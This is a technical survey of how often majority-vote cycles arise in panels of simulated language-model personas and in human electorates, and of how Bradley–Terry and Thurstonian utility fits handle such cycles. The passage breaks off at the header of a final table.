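| Outcomes | Expected share of cyclic triads | Chance of no Condorcet winner | Chance of at least one cycle |
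|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 25% | 46% |
| 373 | 8.8% | 97% | over 99.99% |

The number of triads grows with the cube of the number of outcomes. For 373 outcomes it is

373 × 372 × 371 / 6 = 8,579,746,

and 8.8% of these is about 750,000 cyclic triads. A panel with far more agreement would still almost certainly contain a cycle. If only one triad in a million were cyclic, there would be eight or nine of them. Learning that a panel of this size has "a cycle" therefore tells a developer almost nothing about how well a utility target can match it. A single cyclic triad would force the target to contradict one verdict out of 69,378, while 750,000 would force it to contradict a great many.

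The share of cyclic triads also has a maximum. If there are no ties, every triad without a cycle has exactly one outcome that beats the other two. An outcome with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so the number of cyclic triads is the total number of triads minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all outcomes. This number is largest when all outcomes have the same number of wins. For 373 outcomes, that means 186 wins each and 2.16 million cyclic triads out of 8.6 million, or 25.2%. A rate of 8.8% is about a third of this maximum.

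### The theorem that cycles are almost certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, under impartial culture with at least three personas, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outcomes, n, grows. The chance is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the size of the panel.

The proof divides the outcomes into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture, a persona's ranking within one group is independent of its ranking within another, so the groups form cycles independently. With three personas, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18. The 373 outcomes make 124 groups, with one outcome left over, so the chance that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^124, or about 0.08%. For a large panel, the same argument gives about 0.001%. The proof uses only 124 of the 8.6 million triads, so the true chance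 of having no cycle is smaller.

Liu and colleagues then drop the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. In what they call the Luce model, each outcome has a positive weight. A persona picks its first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks from the remaining outcomes in the same way until it has ranked them all. Every persona uses the same weights and chooses independently of the others. The theorem also requires all the weights to lie between two fixed positive numbers, A and B, however many outcomes there are. The chance of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast, but the constants now depend on A, B and the number of personas.

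This dependence makes the guarantee very weak for realistic panels. In the proof, each ranking of three outcomes has probability at least A²/(6B²), so a group of three forms a cycle with probability at least (A²/(6B²))^m, where m is the number of personas. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, this bound is 1 in 13,824 for three personas. With 373 outcomes, the guaranteed minimum chance of a cycle is then still below 1%. With 21 personas instead of three, it is below 1 in 10²⁶. The true chances may be much higher.

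The theorem also gives little information about the share of triads that are cyclic. The argument works for any positive chance p that a triad is cyclic, since (1 − p)^(n/3) shrinks to zero as n grows. The chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 whether p is 10% or 0.001%, but the panel with the higher p would have ten thousand times as many cyclic triads.

The cycles in the theorem also need to be interpreted with caution because they exist only in the panel. In the Luce model, a persona prefers x to y with probability λ_x/(λ_x + λ_y), where λ_x and λ_y are the outcomes' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. In the population, the outcome with the larger weight always wins, so there is no cycle, and the weights would be a good utility target. Impartial culture is the special case in which all weights are equal and the population is tied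 on every pair. If the panel is a sample, its cycles are chance cycles of the kind described in the previous section.

Larger panels make such cycles rare when the weights differ. For three outcomes with weights 4, 2 and 1, three personas form a cycle 2.5% of the time, and 101 personas do so less than once in a million. Liu and colleagues' theorem holds the number of personas fixed while the number of outcomes grows. Because the weights must fit between A and B, more and more outcomes then have nearly equal weights. The theorem does not cover the opposite case, in which a developer adds personas to a fixed set of outcomes.

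### Populations with cycles of their own

Cycles can be more likely than under impartial culture. Sauermann found the minimum probability of a Condorcet winner, disproving William Gehrlein's claim that impartial culture gives a lower bound. At this minimum, the outcomes are arranged in a circle, and each persona ranks them in order from a random starting point. With three outcomes, this gives the three rankings in the 20-persona example. Three personas who choose among these rankings at random form a cycle with probability 2/9, or 22%, four times the impartial-culture figure. Adding personas makes a cycle more likely, because the majority preferences of the whole population are cyclic.

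With 373 outcomes on the circle, all but one of the 373 rankings place each outcome above the next. Each outcome then beats the next by 99.7% to 0.3%, and these majorities form a cycle through all 373 outcomes. Near-unanimous votes on many pairs therefore do not rule out long cycles.

Sauermann cites a proof by Tsetlin and colleagues that, for three outcomes, impartial culture gives the lowest chance of a Condorcet winner among populations whose own majorities are transitive. So if the same personas in a large panel voted on every pair and well over 8.8% of triads were cyclic, that would suggest that the population's own majorities are cyclic for some triads.

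How common cyclic populations are in theory depends on which populations one considers likely. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six rankings at random, with every mixture equally likely, about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic.

### Outcomes on a line

Shared structure in people's preferences can rule out cycles. The best-known example is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, defines it using outcomes that have positions on a line, the same for everyone. Each persona has a favourite outcome, its peak, and always prefers the closer of two outcomes on the same side of that peak.

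Single-peaked preferences are natural for carbon taxes of $20, $50, $80 and $110 per ton. A persona with such preferences whose favourite is $50 must prefer $80 to $110, but it may rank $20 above or below $80.

Suppose an odd number of personas have single-peaked preferences, and let M be the median of their peaks. Any outcome to the left of M loses to M, because every persona whose peak is at M or to its right prefers M, and these personas are a majority. Any outcome to the right loses for the same reason, so M is the Condorcet winner. If we remove M, the preferences over the remaining outcomes are still single-peaked, so those outcomes have a Condorcet winner too. Repeating this produces a complete ranking that agrees with every majority, so there can be no cycle.

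A panel with an even number of single-peaked personas can have ties but not strict cycles. Every strict win in such a panel has a margin of at least two votes, so adding one more single-peaked persona would make the panel odd without reversing any of these wins. Any strict cycle would therefore remain in the odd panel, where cycles are impossible.

If three outcomes are placed on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. So if each outcome is somebody's last choice, no ordering of the three makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. This is true of the 20-persona panel, where 8 personas rank C last, 7 rank A last and 5 rank B last. With B in the middle, 15 of the 20 personas have single-peaked preferences, but the cycle still occurs, so it is not enough for most of the panel to have single-peaked preferences on the same line.

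Outcomes from unrelated domains are likely to fail the test. For example, the outcomes might be "you receive a kayak", "the government introduces a carbon tax" and "you get a pay rise". A persona who is afraid of water may rank the kayak last, a coal miner the carbon tax, and a wealthy retiree the pay rise. No single ordering along a line fits all three personas, because they are weighing up different things. Conitzer notes that cycles can arise even in politics when candidates differ on both social and economic issues.

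In a broad set of outcomes, most triads mix domains like this. If 373 outcomes were spread evenly over ten domains, only about 1% of triads would lie within a single domain. But a triad that fails the test isn't necessarily cyclic. If nearly everyone ranks the pay rise first, it beats both of the others, so there is no cycle, however the minority ranks the three.

Preferences with more than one dimension still have some structure. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters have preferences based on a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner exists 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. With fifty options, a large impartial-culture panel would have one only 16% of the time.

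### Blocs

Polarisation into two blocs cannot cause a cycle if the members of each bloc share the same ranking. One of the blocs must contain at least half of the panel. If x strictly beats y, more than half of the personas chose x, so at least one member of that bloc prefers x to y, and therefore the whole bloc does. Every strict win thus agrees with the bloc's ranking, so the wins cannot form a cycle. The same argument applies to any panel in which at least half of the personas share a ranking.

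A strict cycle therefore needs at least three different rankings, with fewer than half of the panel holding any one of them. In the 20-persona example, the largest bloc has 8 members. The cycle disappeared when resampling raised one group to 10, because that group was then half of the panel.

Only the ranking of the three outcomes in question matters here. Two personas will rarely rank all 373 outcomes identically, but three outcomes have only six possible rankings, so half the panel can easily form a bloc on a particular triad. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. A panel divided equally among all six rankings has no large bloc, but it has no cycle either, because every pair is tied.

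In a panel like Mazeika and colleagues' citizen assembly, majority votes could not form a strict cycle if each persona's ranking depended only on its label of Democrat or Republican and the same personas voted on every pair. A cycle in such a fixed panel would therefore mean that something else affected the votes, such as age, income or the voting model's inconsistency. This test doesn't work for the assembly itself, because fresh personas voted on each pair.

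Discussion can create large blocs where none existed. In Columbu and colleagues' simulation, each voter repeatedly looks at the voters with similar rankings and adopts their majority ranking if it is transitive. With five outcomes, the chance of a transitive result rises from 54% to about 90% when "similar" means disagreeing on no more than 80% of pairs. When every voter looks at the whole panel, the chance falls back to 54%, because a panel that starts with a cycle has no transitive majority ranking for anyone to adopt. Discussion at the 80% setting also reduces diversity, leaving only about a tenth of the possible rankings when there are more than five outcomes.

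## How often have cycles been observed in human electorates and persona panels?

In theory, the share of cyclic triads can range from zero to about 25%, and it is 8.8% for a large group with random rankings. Survey estimates for national electorates are very close to zero. The evidence for persona panels is only indirect, and it is conflicting.

### National elections

*On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reports the largest count. It uses surveys from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a research programme whose national teams ask voters the same questions after an election. The data cover 253 elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents.

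The respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated parties below all rated ones. They then counted voters' preferences between every pair. Rankings made from ratings are always transitive, so any cycle in these data must come from disagreement between voters.

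Barbaro and Kurella found 5 cyclic triads among 8,099, or 0.06%, whereas random rankings would have produced about 710. Only one of the cycles, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, left no Condorcet winner. The other four, each in a different election, were among lower-ranked candidates. Such cycles would not affect the choice of a president but would affect a utility target.

They also resampled each election's respondents 10,000 times. In 249 elections, no resample had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. In two parliamentary elections, such cycles appeared in 1.1% and 0.02% of resamples. The cycle in Peru's 2011 election disappeared in about 70% of resamples. Peru's 2021 election had a Condorcet winner in the original survey but had none in about 11% of resamples.

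Barbaro and Kurella conclude that Peru probably had no cycle in either year, but the surveys are too small to settle either case. Their test rejects a cycle whenever more than 5% of resamples lack one, a hard standard for any close election to meet. The 20-persona panel would fail it too, since its cycle appears in only 62% of resamples. The matching test for the absence of a cycle would also require them to reject the view that Peru had none in 2021.

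Barbaro and Kurella also ran a second check, which is more relevant to persona panels. People who are indifferent between two parties make cycles less likely, so they broke the ties by adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating. Cycles then appeared in more than 5% of replications in four elections, including 10.7% for Peru's 2011 election. Personas who must answer "A" or "B" can't express indifference, so a panel might have slightly more cycles than an electorate with the same tastes.

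Earlier research had identified two national elections with a likely cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016. Neither is among the 253 elections, because the surveys begin in 1996 and the American ones usually asked about only two candidates. Adding both would raise the share of elections without a Condorcet winner from 1 in 253 to 3 in 255, or about 1%.

Rates this low are reassuring for elections because there are few parties. But at a rate of 0.06%, a set of 373 outcomes would have about 5,300 cyclic triads.

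### Left and right

Barbaro and Kurella suggest that cycles are rare because ideology shapes how people see parties, which makes many preferences single-peaked. To show that ideology matters, they compared each respondent's position on an 11-point left–right scale with each party's position. Every point of distance lowered the party's rating by 0.46 points on average, across 1.87 million ratings. They also found that Condorcet winners are often parties near the centre, even small ones, as one would expect if the median voter decides. The Dutch party Democrats 66 won only 7% of the vote in 2010 and was the sixth-largest party, but would have beaten each of the others in a two-way vote.

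The regression shows that ideology affects ratings, but it can't show that ideology prevents cycles. Testing that would require comparing elections with and without cycles, and too few had cycles. Barbaro and Kurella acknowledge this and offer their explanation as a hypothesis.

Their figures also suggest that left–right ideology isn't the whole explanation. The regression accounts for only 27% of the variance in ratings, so many people's rankings are probably not strictly single-peaked. They report that the effect of distance does not vary significantly between elections, but their variance estimate of 0.071 implies a standard deviation of 0.27, more than half the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, a point of distance lowered ratings by less than 0.1 in roughly a tenth of the elections. That would be more than 20 elections, most of them without a cycle, since at most five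 elections had one.

Something else must have prevented cycles in most of these, possibly broad agreement about particular parties. If nearly everyone dislikes an extremist party, whatever their reasons, it loses to all the others and can't be part of a cycle.

This second explanation would be better news for a developer than the first, because personas may agree that some outcomes are much better than others even when the outcomes can't be placed on a common left–right scale.

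### Votes outside politics

Barbaro and Kurella say that studies of non-political votes, such as elections for president of the American Psychological Association, find cycles more often. They think the lack of a shared ideology may be the reason. They give no rates for these studies, so developers can't tell how much more common the cycles are. Members of a professional association are also choosing between candidates for one job, while most persona panels compare a much wider range of options.

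The testing of language models offers a closer analogy to a mixed set of outcomes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures as voters. It takes three measures at a time from a list that includes accuracy, running time and length of output, and counts each as a vote for whichever of two models does better on it. It then looks for three models that beat each other in a circle on each subject in a widely used knowledge test. It finds that cycles are widespread when the three measures include both accuracy and efficiency.

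This supports the idea that voters who judge by unrelated criteria produce cycles. But *Beyond Arrow* counts a subject as cyclic if any three measures produce even one cycle, which makes cycles look much more common than the share of cyclic triads would. Three measures are also a very small electorate. They may have less in common than human voters do, since there is no reason to expect a fast model to be accurate, while people who disagree about taxes may still agree about hospitals.

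### No published count for persona panels

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of majority cycles in a panel of language-model personas. Mazeika and colleagues report cycle rates for single models, not for their simulated citizen assembly.

The largest study of voting personas, *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), doesn't count cycles in majority votes. Majumdar and colleagues created more than 50,000 personas from real voters' survey answers and simulated 363 elections. They report that the personas were less transitive than people, meaning that a persona's choices changed more with the type of ballot, for example between picking a single project and giving every project a score. People's choices on different ballots matched 97% of the time, compared with 71% to 76% for four language models. These percentages measure the consistency of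 individual voters and don't involve a majority vote. The study's "Condorcet pairwise matches" measure agreement between two ballots or two election results.

Of the 363 elections, 21 were US national elections with two options, where a cycle is impossible. The other 342 simulated a participatory budget in the Swiss city of Aarau, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. These had either 5 or 33 projects, giving 10 or 5,456 triads, so majority cycles could have occurred. Recounting the personas' ballots pair by pair could reveal any that did.

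However, the result would be hard to compare with that of a panel that votes on every pair. In the 33-project vote, each resident had ten points to distribute, so every ballot gave no points to at least 23 projects and expressed no preference among them. Many pairwise majorities would therefore depend on a small fraction of the voters.

### How alike personas are

Without a direct count of cycles, the best clue to how often they occur is how much personas disagree. A strict cycle needs at least three different rankings, and personas who voted purely by party would have only two.

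Personas can be far more uniform than the people they represent. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* gave 640 personas, built from Korean census data, eight policy questions with two options each. The more popular option averaged 87% among the personas and 59% in the human surveys. It got 65% or less on only one question among the personas, compared with six in the human surveys.

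The study also found that personas were more uniform than real people of the same sex, age group, education and region. On the original questionnaire, two personas from the same demographic group chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents from the same group.

A cycle needs at least three options, and even then lopsided votes leave little room for one. The three majority shares in a cycle can add up to at most 200%, so if one pair splits 90–10, neither of the other two majorities can exceed 60%. If a panel's votes on world outcomes were as one-sided as the Korean personas' votes on policy, most triads could not be cyclic.

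In the Korean results, personas sometimes gave nearly uniform answers that differed from the model's own opinion. On one question about climate strategy, the model chose the first option 1% of the time without a persona and 97% of the time with full profiles. On another, about climate technology, the share fell from 100% to 12%. The profiles had a large effect, but they moved nearly all the personas in the same direction. A developer who sees a big difference between a panel and the model without personas might therefore wrongly conclude that the personas represent a range of views.

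Majumdar and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in Llama3-8B. Its ballots concentrated on a limited set of projects, which made its choices look more consistent across ballot types than those of the other models.

There is less evidence about the influence of party. When Majumdar and colleagues left political views out of the Aarau personas' profiles, the match with the real voters' choices fell by only 3.5%, the smallest drop for any type of information. Leaving out the voters' project preferences reduced it by 18.1%. Party may matter much more in Mazeika and colleagues' assembly, where the prompts specify which views personas should avoid because of their party.

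A panel could still produce cycles even if party strongly affected its votes, because the votes of two equal and opposed parties nearly cancel, so smaller influences decide the majority.

### How much personas can disagree

More distinctive profiles produce much more disagreement. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of seven personas played by Google's Gemma-3-27B. They were the default assistant, which had no profile, and six others, including a mathematician who dislikes vague tasks, a slacker who avoids effort and an "evil" character who enjoys causing harm. Each persona repeatedly chose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities to each persona's choices.

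The correlations between these utilities were mostly positive but weak, ranging from −0.27 between the slacker and the evil character to 0.51 between the mathematician and a power-seeking strategist. By contrast, telling the assistant that it was a helpful assistant barely changed its utilities, with a correlation of 0.975 between those with and without the prompt.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement in an ordinary panel. To get a diverse set, Gilg and colleagues grouped 16 personas by their preferences and picked one from each group. Few people in a census resemble the evil character. The personas also chose which task to do rather than judging states of the world, and the study included no majority vote.

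Weak correlations need not produce cycles, either. Suppose each persona's utility for an outcome is the sum of a part that all personas share and a personal part that is independent of everyone else's. If both parts are Gaussian and any two personas' utilities have a correlation of ρ, the majority's share in a typical (median) pair of outcomes is

Φ(0.67 √(ρ/(1 − ρ))).

With ρ = 0.2, this is 63%. When ρ is above zero, a majority of the whole population always prefers the outcome with the higher shared part, so there are no cycles. A small panel can still produce cycles by chance. With ρ = 0, seven personas would form a cycle on 7.5% of triads, as under impartial culture.

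Cycles persist in a large panel only if groups of personas disagree systematically. In the 20-persona panel, for example, any two of the three groups have a correlation of −0.5 over A, B and C when first, second and third choices get 3, 2 and 1 points. The same personas could agree about hundreds of other outcomes, which would make their overall correlation positive. An average correlation over thousands of outcomes can therefore be positive even if there are many triads like this one.

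In Gilg and colleagues' first set of 16 personas, two dimensions captured 52% of the variation in utilities over 500 tasks, so almost half of it lay outside them. Preferences that vary along several dimensions lack the protection against cycles that a single left–right scale gives. A panel with distinctive profiles and a mixed set of outcomes could therefore have a higher cycle rate than national electorates, but we can't tell from the correlations how much higher.

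### Why single-model rates do not carry over

Mazeika and colleagues collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models and checked randomly sampled triads for cycles within each model's choices. Cycles were rarer in larger models and occurred in less than 1% of triads for the largest.

Later studies gave similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models in four domains, including national policies and saving animals' lives. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and the models passed the paper's transitivity checks. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that judges pairs of texts, on every pair from a set of 80 responses. Of the 82,160 triads, 639 (0.78%) were cyclic.

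Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, review earlier studies and conclude that cycles are common when language models compare items in pairs, that their frequency depends on the model and the task, and that weaker models produce more of them. One of the studies they cite found more cycles among items of similar quality.

| Who chose | Between what | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|---|
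| Voters in 253 elections (Barbaro and Kurella) | Parties or candidates | 0.06% |
| Largest single models (Mazeika and colleagues) | States of the world | Under 1% |
| One judging model (*JEV versus LLMs*) | Written responses | 0.78% |
| Persona panels | Any outcomes | No published count |

The second and third rates measure how often one chooser's choices contradict each other, whereas a majority cycle only requires choosers to disagree with each other. Every persona in the 20-persona panel is consistent, but the panel's majority votes form a cycle on its only triad. In the circular population from the previous section, no persona has a cycle either, but the majority votes produce cycles at the maximum possible rate of 25.2%.

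Pokharel and colleagues describe a method in which a single judge picks a ranking at random on each run and answers every question from it. No run contains a cycle, but if a developer took the majority over a large number of runs, 8.8% of triads would be cyclic, because the runs act like voters with random rankings.

They use this example to argue that consistency within a run and agreement between runs are separate properties, and their experiments support this. They asked three language models to prioritise people for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama always had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs. So a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee that a model's rankings will be similar in another run, and it is even weaker evidence that different personas will agree.

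The inference fails in the other direction too. If personas have cycles because they make independent mistakes around the same ranking, a large panel will average out the mistakes, so its majorities will be transitive and its cycle rate will be lower than its members'.

The cycle rate of a single model is a reasonable forecast for a panel only if the persona profiles do not affect the answers, because the panel is then in effect one model answering each question many times. Such a panel would have a low cycle rate because its personas fail to represent real disagreement. A developer who finds few cycles should therefore compare the panel's vote shares with a human survey before concluding that the population's preferences fit a utility function.

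## What does fitting a random-utility model do to a cycle?

A developer who wants a single utility for each outcome will usually fit a random-utility model to the vote shares. The model adds random noise to each outcome's utility and predicts that the outcome with the higher total wins the vote. The fit produces a utility for every outcome even when the majorities form a cycle. These utilities then contradict at least one majority, and which majority they contradict can depend on how often the developer asked about each pair.

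### Two formulas and one fitting method

The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome x a score s(x) and sets

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))).

The Thurstonian model draws each outcome's utility from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If the draws are independent, the difference between two of them is also Gaussian, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

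where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The classical version gives every outcome the same variance, while Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains where the two shapes of noise come from. Gaussian noise is natural if an impression averages many small influences. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the impression is instead the strongest of those influences. With equal variances, the two models usually give very similar results.

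Developers usually fit either model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the observed votes most probable. If n personas voted on a pair and a fraction p of them chose x over y, the fit maximises the sum over all pairs of

n · [p log P(x over y) + (1 − p) log P(y over x)].

This is the loss Mazeika and colleagues used to train a model on their simulated citizen assembly, apart from the sign and the vote counts. Their model could learn each vote share separately, but here all the probabilities must come from one set of utilities.

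Some sets of votes have no finite fit. If all 20 personas rank an outcome D first, raising D's score always makes the votes more probable, so the best score is infinite. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that a finite fit exists only if no group of outcomes wins all its votes against outcomes outside the group. Developers can avoid the problem by adding a small penalty for large scores.

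Noothigattu and colleagues also question using these models for groups. The noise in these models originally represented one person's imprecise judgement. In the kidney-allocation study they discuss, researchers pooled the answers of many online workers and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model. Fitting one to a persona panel likewise treats the preferences of the 7 personas who prefer B to A in the 20-persona example as random errors by a single chooser, although those personas have a consistent ranking of their own.

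### Why Gaussian noise rules out cycles

The Thurstonian model predicts a majority for x over y exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y), because the denominator in its formula is always positive and Φ is above 1/2 exactly when its argument is above zero. The variances affect the size of the majority but not which option wins. The predicted majorities therefore follow the order of the means and can't form a cycle.

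A model with a separate variance for each outcome can still violate strong stochastic transitivity, which is guaranteed only when the noise is the same for every outcome. Suppose the means of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and their standard deviations are 0.05, 0.05 and 1. The model predicts that A beats B with 92% of the vote, B beats C with 54%, and A beats C with 58%. To satisfy the condition, A would have to beat C with at least 92%.

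Independence alone doesn't prevent cycles. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of Efron's dice, whose faces are:

- 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability. The rolls are independent, but their noise distributions have very different shapes. The first die beats the second even though its average roll is lower (2.67 against 3). This can't happen with Gaussian noise, because the difference between two Gaussian draws is symmetric around the difference between their means.

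Utilities that depend on each other can also produce cycles, as in the mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to single models. The same happens if we draw one of the 20 personas at random and give its first, second and third choices utilities of 3, 2 and 1, because all three utilities come from the same persona. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the persona's identity "hidden context", because it affects the votes but the fitted utilities don't depend on it. Correlated utilities can't produce a cycle if they are jointly Gaussian, because the difference between any two is then Gaussian and the option with the higher mean wins.

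This kind of model describes the panel well but doesn't give the developer a single utility. Averaging the personas' utilities gives 2.05 for A, 2.10 for B and 1.85 for C, which puts B above A even though 13 of the 20 personas prefer A to B.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

The Bradley–Terry fit arrives at the same order. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score no longer improves the likelihood. Setting the derivative for x's score to zero gives

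Σ n(x,y) · p(x,y) = Σ n(x,y) · P(x over y),

where both sums run over all outcomes y that the personas compared with x. The left side is the number of votes that x won, and the right side is the number that the model predicts. The fit therefore matches each outcome's total wins, but it doesn't have to match the result of any particular pair.

If the personas compared every pair equally often, the counts cancel. The left side of the equation is then an outcome's Borda score, the sum of its vote shares against all others, and the right side is the total the model predicts. If the fit gives x a higher score than z, the model predicts that x does better than z against every other outcome and that x beats z. So x has a higher predicted total than z and, since the two sides are equal, a higher Borda score. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order as their Borda scores.

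Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for votes on uniformly sampled pairs, and their proof includes a penalty on large scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) derives the same result from the same condition on the derivatives, and warns that the result may not hold when some pairs get more votes than others. The equivalence also depends on fitting the vote shares. If the developer records only which outcome won each pair, the fit follows the Copeland rule instead.

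A perfectly even cycle gives every outcome the same score. If a third of the panel holds each of the three rankings from the 20-persona example, every outcome wins 2/3 of the votes against one rival and 1/3 against the other, so all the Borda scores are 1. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the extreme case in which every pairwise vote in the cycle is unanimous, and the scores are again equal. A model trained towards these scores would rate A and B equally, although at least two thirds of the panel preferred A.

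### The 20-persona example

In the 20-persona example, A has a Borda score of 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05, B has 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10, and C has 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. The Bradley–Terry scores, set to sum to zero, are about 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20. They rank the outcomes B>A>C, which contradicts two of the three majority verdicts.

| Verdict | Panel's vote share | Fitted vote share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
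| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fit lowers the winner's share in each pairing by 17 points. If it lowers A's share against B, it must raise A's share against C by the same amount to keep A's total wins correct. This lowers C's share against A, so C's share against B must rise, which lowers B's share against C. Only B's majority over C is large enough to remain a majority after the drop.

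For any cycle of three outcomes with equal numbers of votes on each pair, A scores above B when

share(A over B) + share(A over C) > share(B over A) + share(B over C).

Since the two shares for any pair sum to 1, this condition is equivalent to share(A over B) exceeding the average of the three shares in the cycle. That average is 66.7% in the example, so the 65% majority for A over B is just below it. If one persona switched from B>C>A to C>A>B, the votes would be 14–6, 14–6 and 12–8. The cycle would be the same, but the fitted order would change to A>B>C.

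The order of A and B also depends on whether C is in the set. If the personas compared only A and B, the fit would put A 0.62 above B. Adding C puts B above A, although no persona's preference between A and B has changed. This is the violation of Arrow's independence condition described in the first section.

The direct vote between two outcomes matters even less in a larger set. With 373 outcomes, a 65–35 win over B adds 0.30 to A's lead in Borda score. B can cancel that lead by doing 0.08 percentage points better than A, on average, against the other 371 outcomes. A and B then have nearly equal scores even though almost two thirds of the panel prefer A, and this can happen without any cycle.

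The scores depend only on each outcome's total wins, so very different panels can produce identical scores. Hamilton and colleagues show that moving one vote from the winner to the loser in each pair of a cyclic triad leaves every outcome's total unchanged. Moving four votes in each pair of the 20-persona example gives the second panel below, and moving six gives the third.

| Panel | A against B | B against C | C against A | Majority verdicts |
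|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-persona example | 13–7 | 15–5 | 12–8 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Four votes moved | 9–11 | 11–9 | 8–12 | B beats A, A beats C, B beats C |
| Six votes moved | 7–13 | 9–11 | 6–14 | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |

A has 21 wins, B has 22 and C has 17 in every row, so every panel gets the same fitted scores. Yet the second panel has an ordinary majority ranking, and the third has a cycle in the opposite direction. A developer who keeps only the scores can't tell which panel they came from.

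### Separate variances can change the order

A Thurstonian model with equal variances gives the same order as Bradley–Terry in the example and almost the same vote shares. With separate variances, the best fit instead has a very noisy utility for A and almost fixed utilities for B and C that are very close together. A then has nearly the same chance of beating either of them, and the best compromise is 52.5%, halfway between A's 65% against B and its 40% against C. The small gap between B and C can still be large enough relative to their noise for the model to match B's 75% against C exactly.

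The resulting order, A>B>C, contradicts only one majority vote. But the gap between the means of B and C is very small compared with A's noise, so the target barely distinguishes between two outcomes on which the panel voted 15–5. The likelihood also keeps rising as the noise in B and C shrinks towards zero, so the result depends on when the fitting program stops or on any limits it places on the variances. A cycle can therefore make the order of the utilities depend on a technical assumption about noise that is unrelated to what the personas want.

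### How the choice of pairs changes the order

So far, every pair has had the same number of votes. Suppose the developer collects three times as many votes on A against B as on each of the other pairs, and the vote shares stay the same. The fitted scores become 0.26 for A, −0.06 for B and −0.20 for C, so the order changes from B>A>C to A>B>C.

The extra votes give the 65% share for A over B more weight, so the model fits that share more closely and the other two less closely. A overtakes B once their pair has more than 7/6 as many votes as each of the others, so a small imbalance is enough. If the developer instead collects more than twice as many votes on C against A as on each of the other pairs, the order becomes B>C>A. The same vote shares can therefore give three different orders.

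Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true and predicted choice probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores matches every probability exactly, the mismatch is zero under any weights, so uneven sampling doesn't bias the result. No set of scores can match a cycle, so the fitted scores depend on how often each pair appears.

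A random-utility fit can contradict the majority ranking even without a cycle. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a>b>c, but the fit puts b first. They also tested pairs with equal numbers of votes, drawing the three vote shares at random from those consistent with a majority ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit contradicted that ranking 16.6% of the time.

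Adaptive querying, which Mazeika and colleagues use to measure single models, creates uneven weights by design. They first fit a Thurstonian model to a random selection of pairs. Then they repeatedly query new pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have been compared only a few times, and refit the model each time.

Using this method to save votes would be risky in a persona panel with cycles. Suppose the developer has asked the 20 personas about A against B and B against C, but not about C against A. A Bradley–Terry model fits these two votes perfectly and predicts that A would beat C with 85% of the vote. The adaptive rule therefore gives this pair low priority, although only a vote on it could reveal the cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step, which adds the model's prediction as a label for any missing pair if the predicted vote share is high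 enough. With a threshold of 80%, this step would record a win for A over C, although 12 of the 20 personas prefer C.

The starting pairs can decide the order too. Leaving out any one of the three pairs gives a perfect fit to the other two, but a different ranking each time:

| Missing pair | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Panel's actual share |
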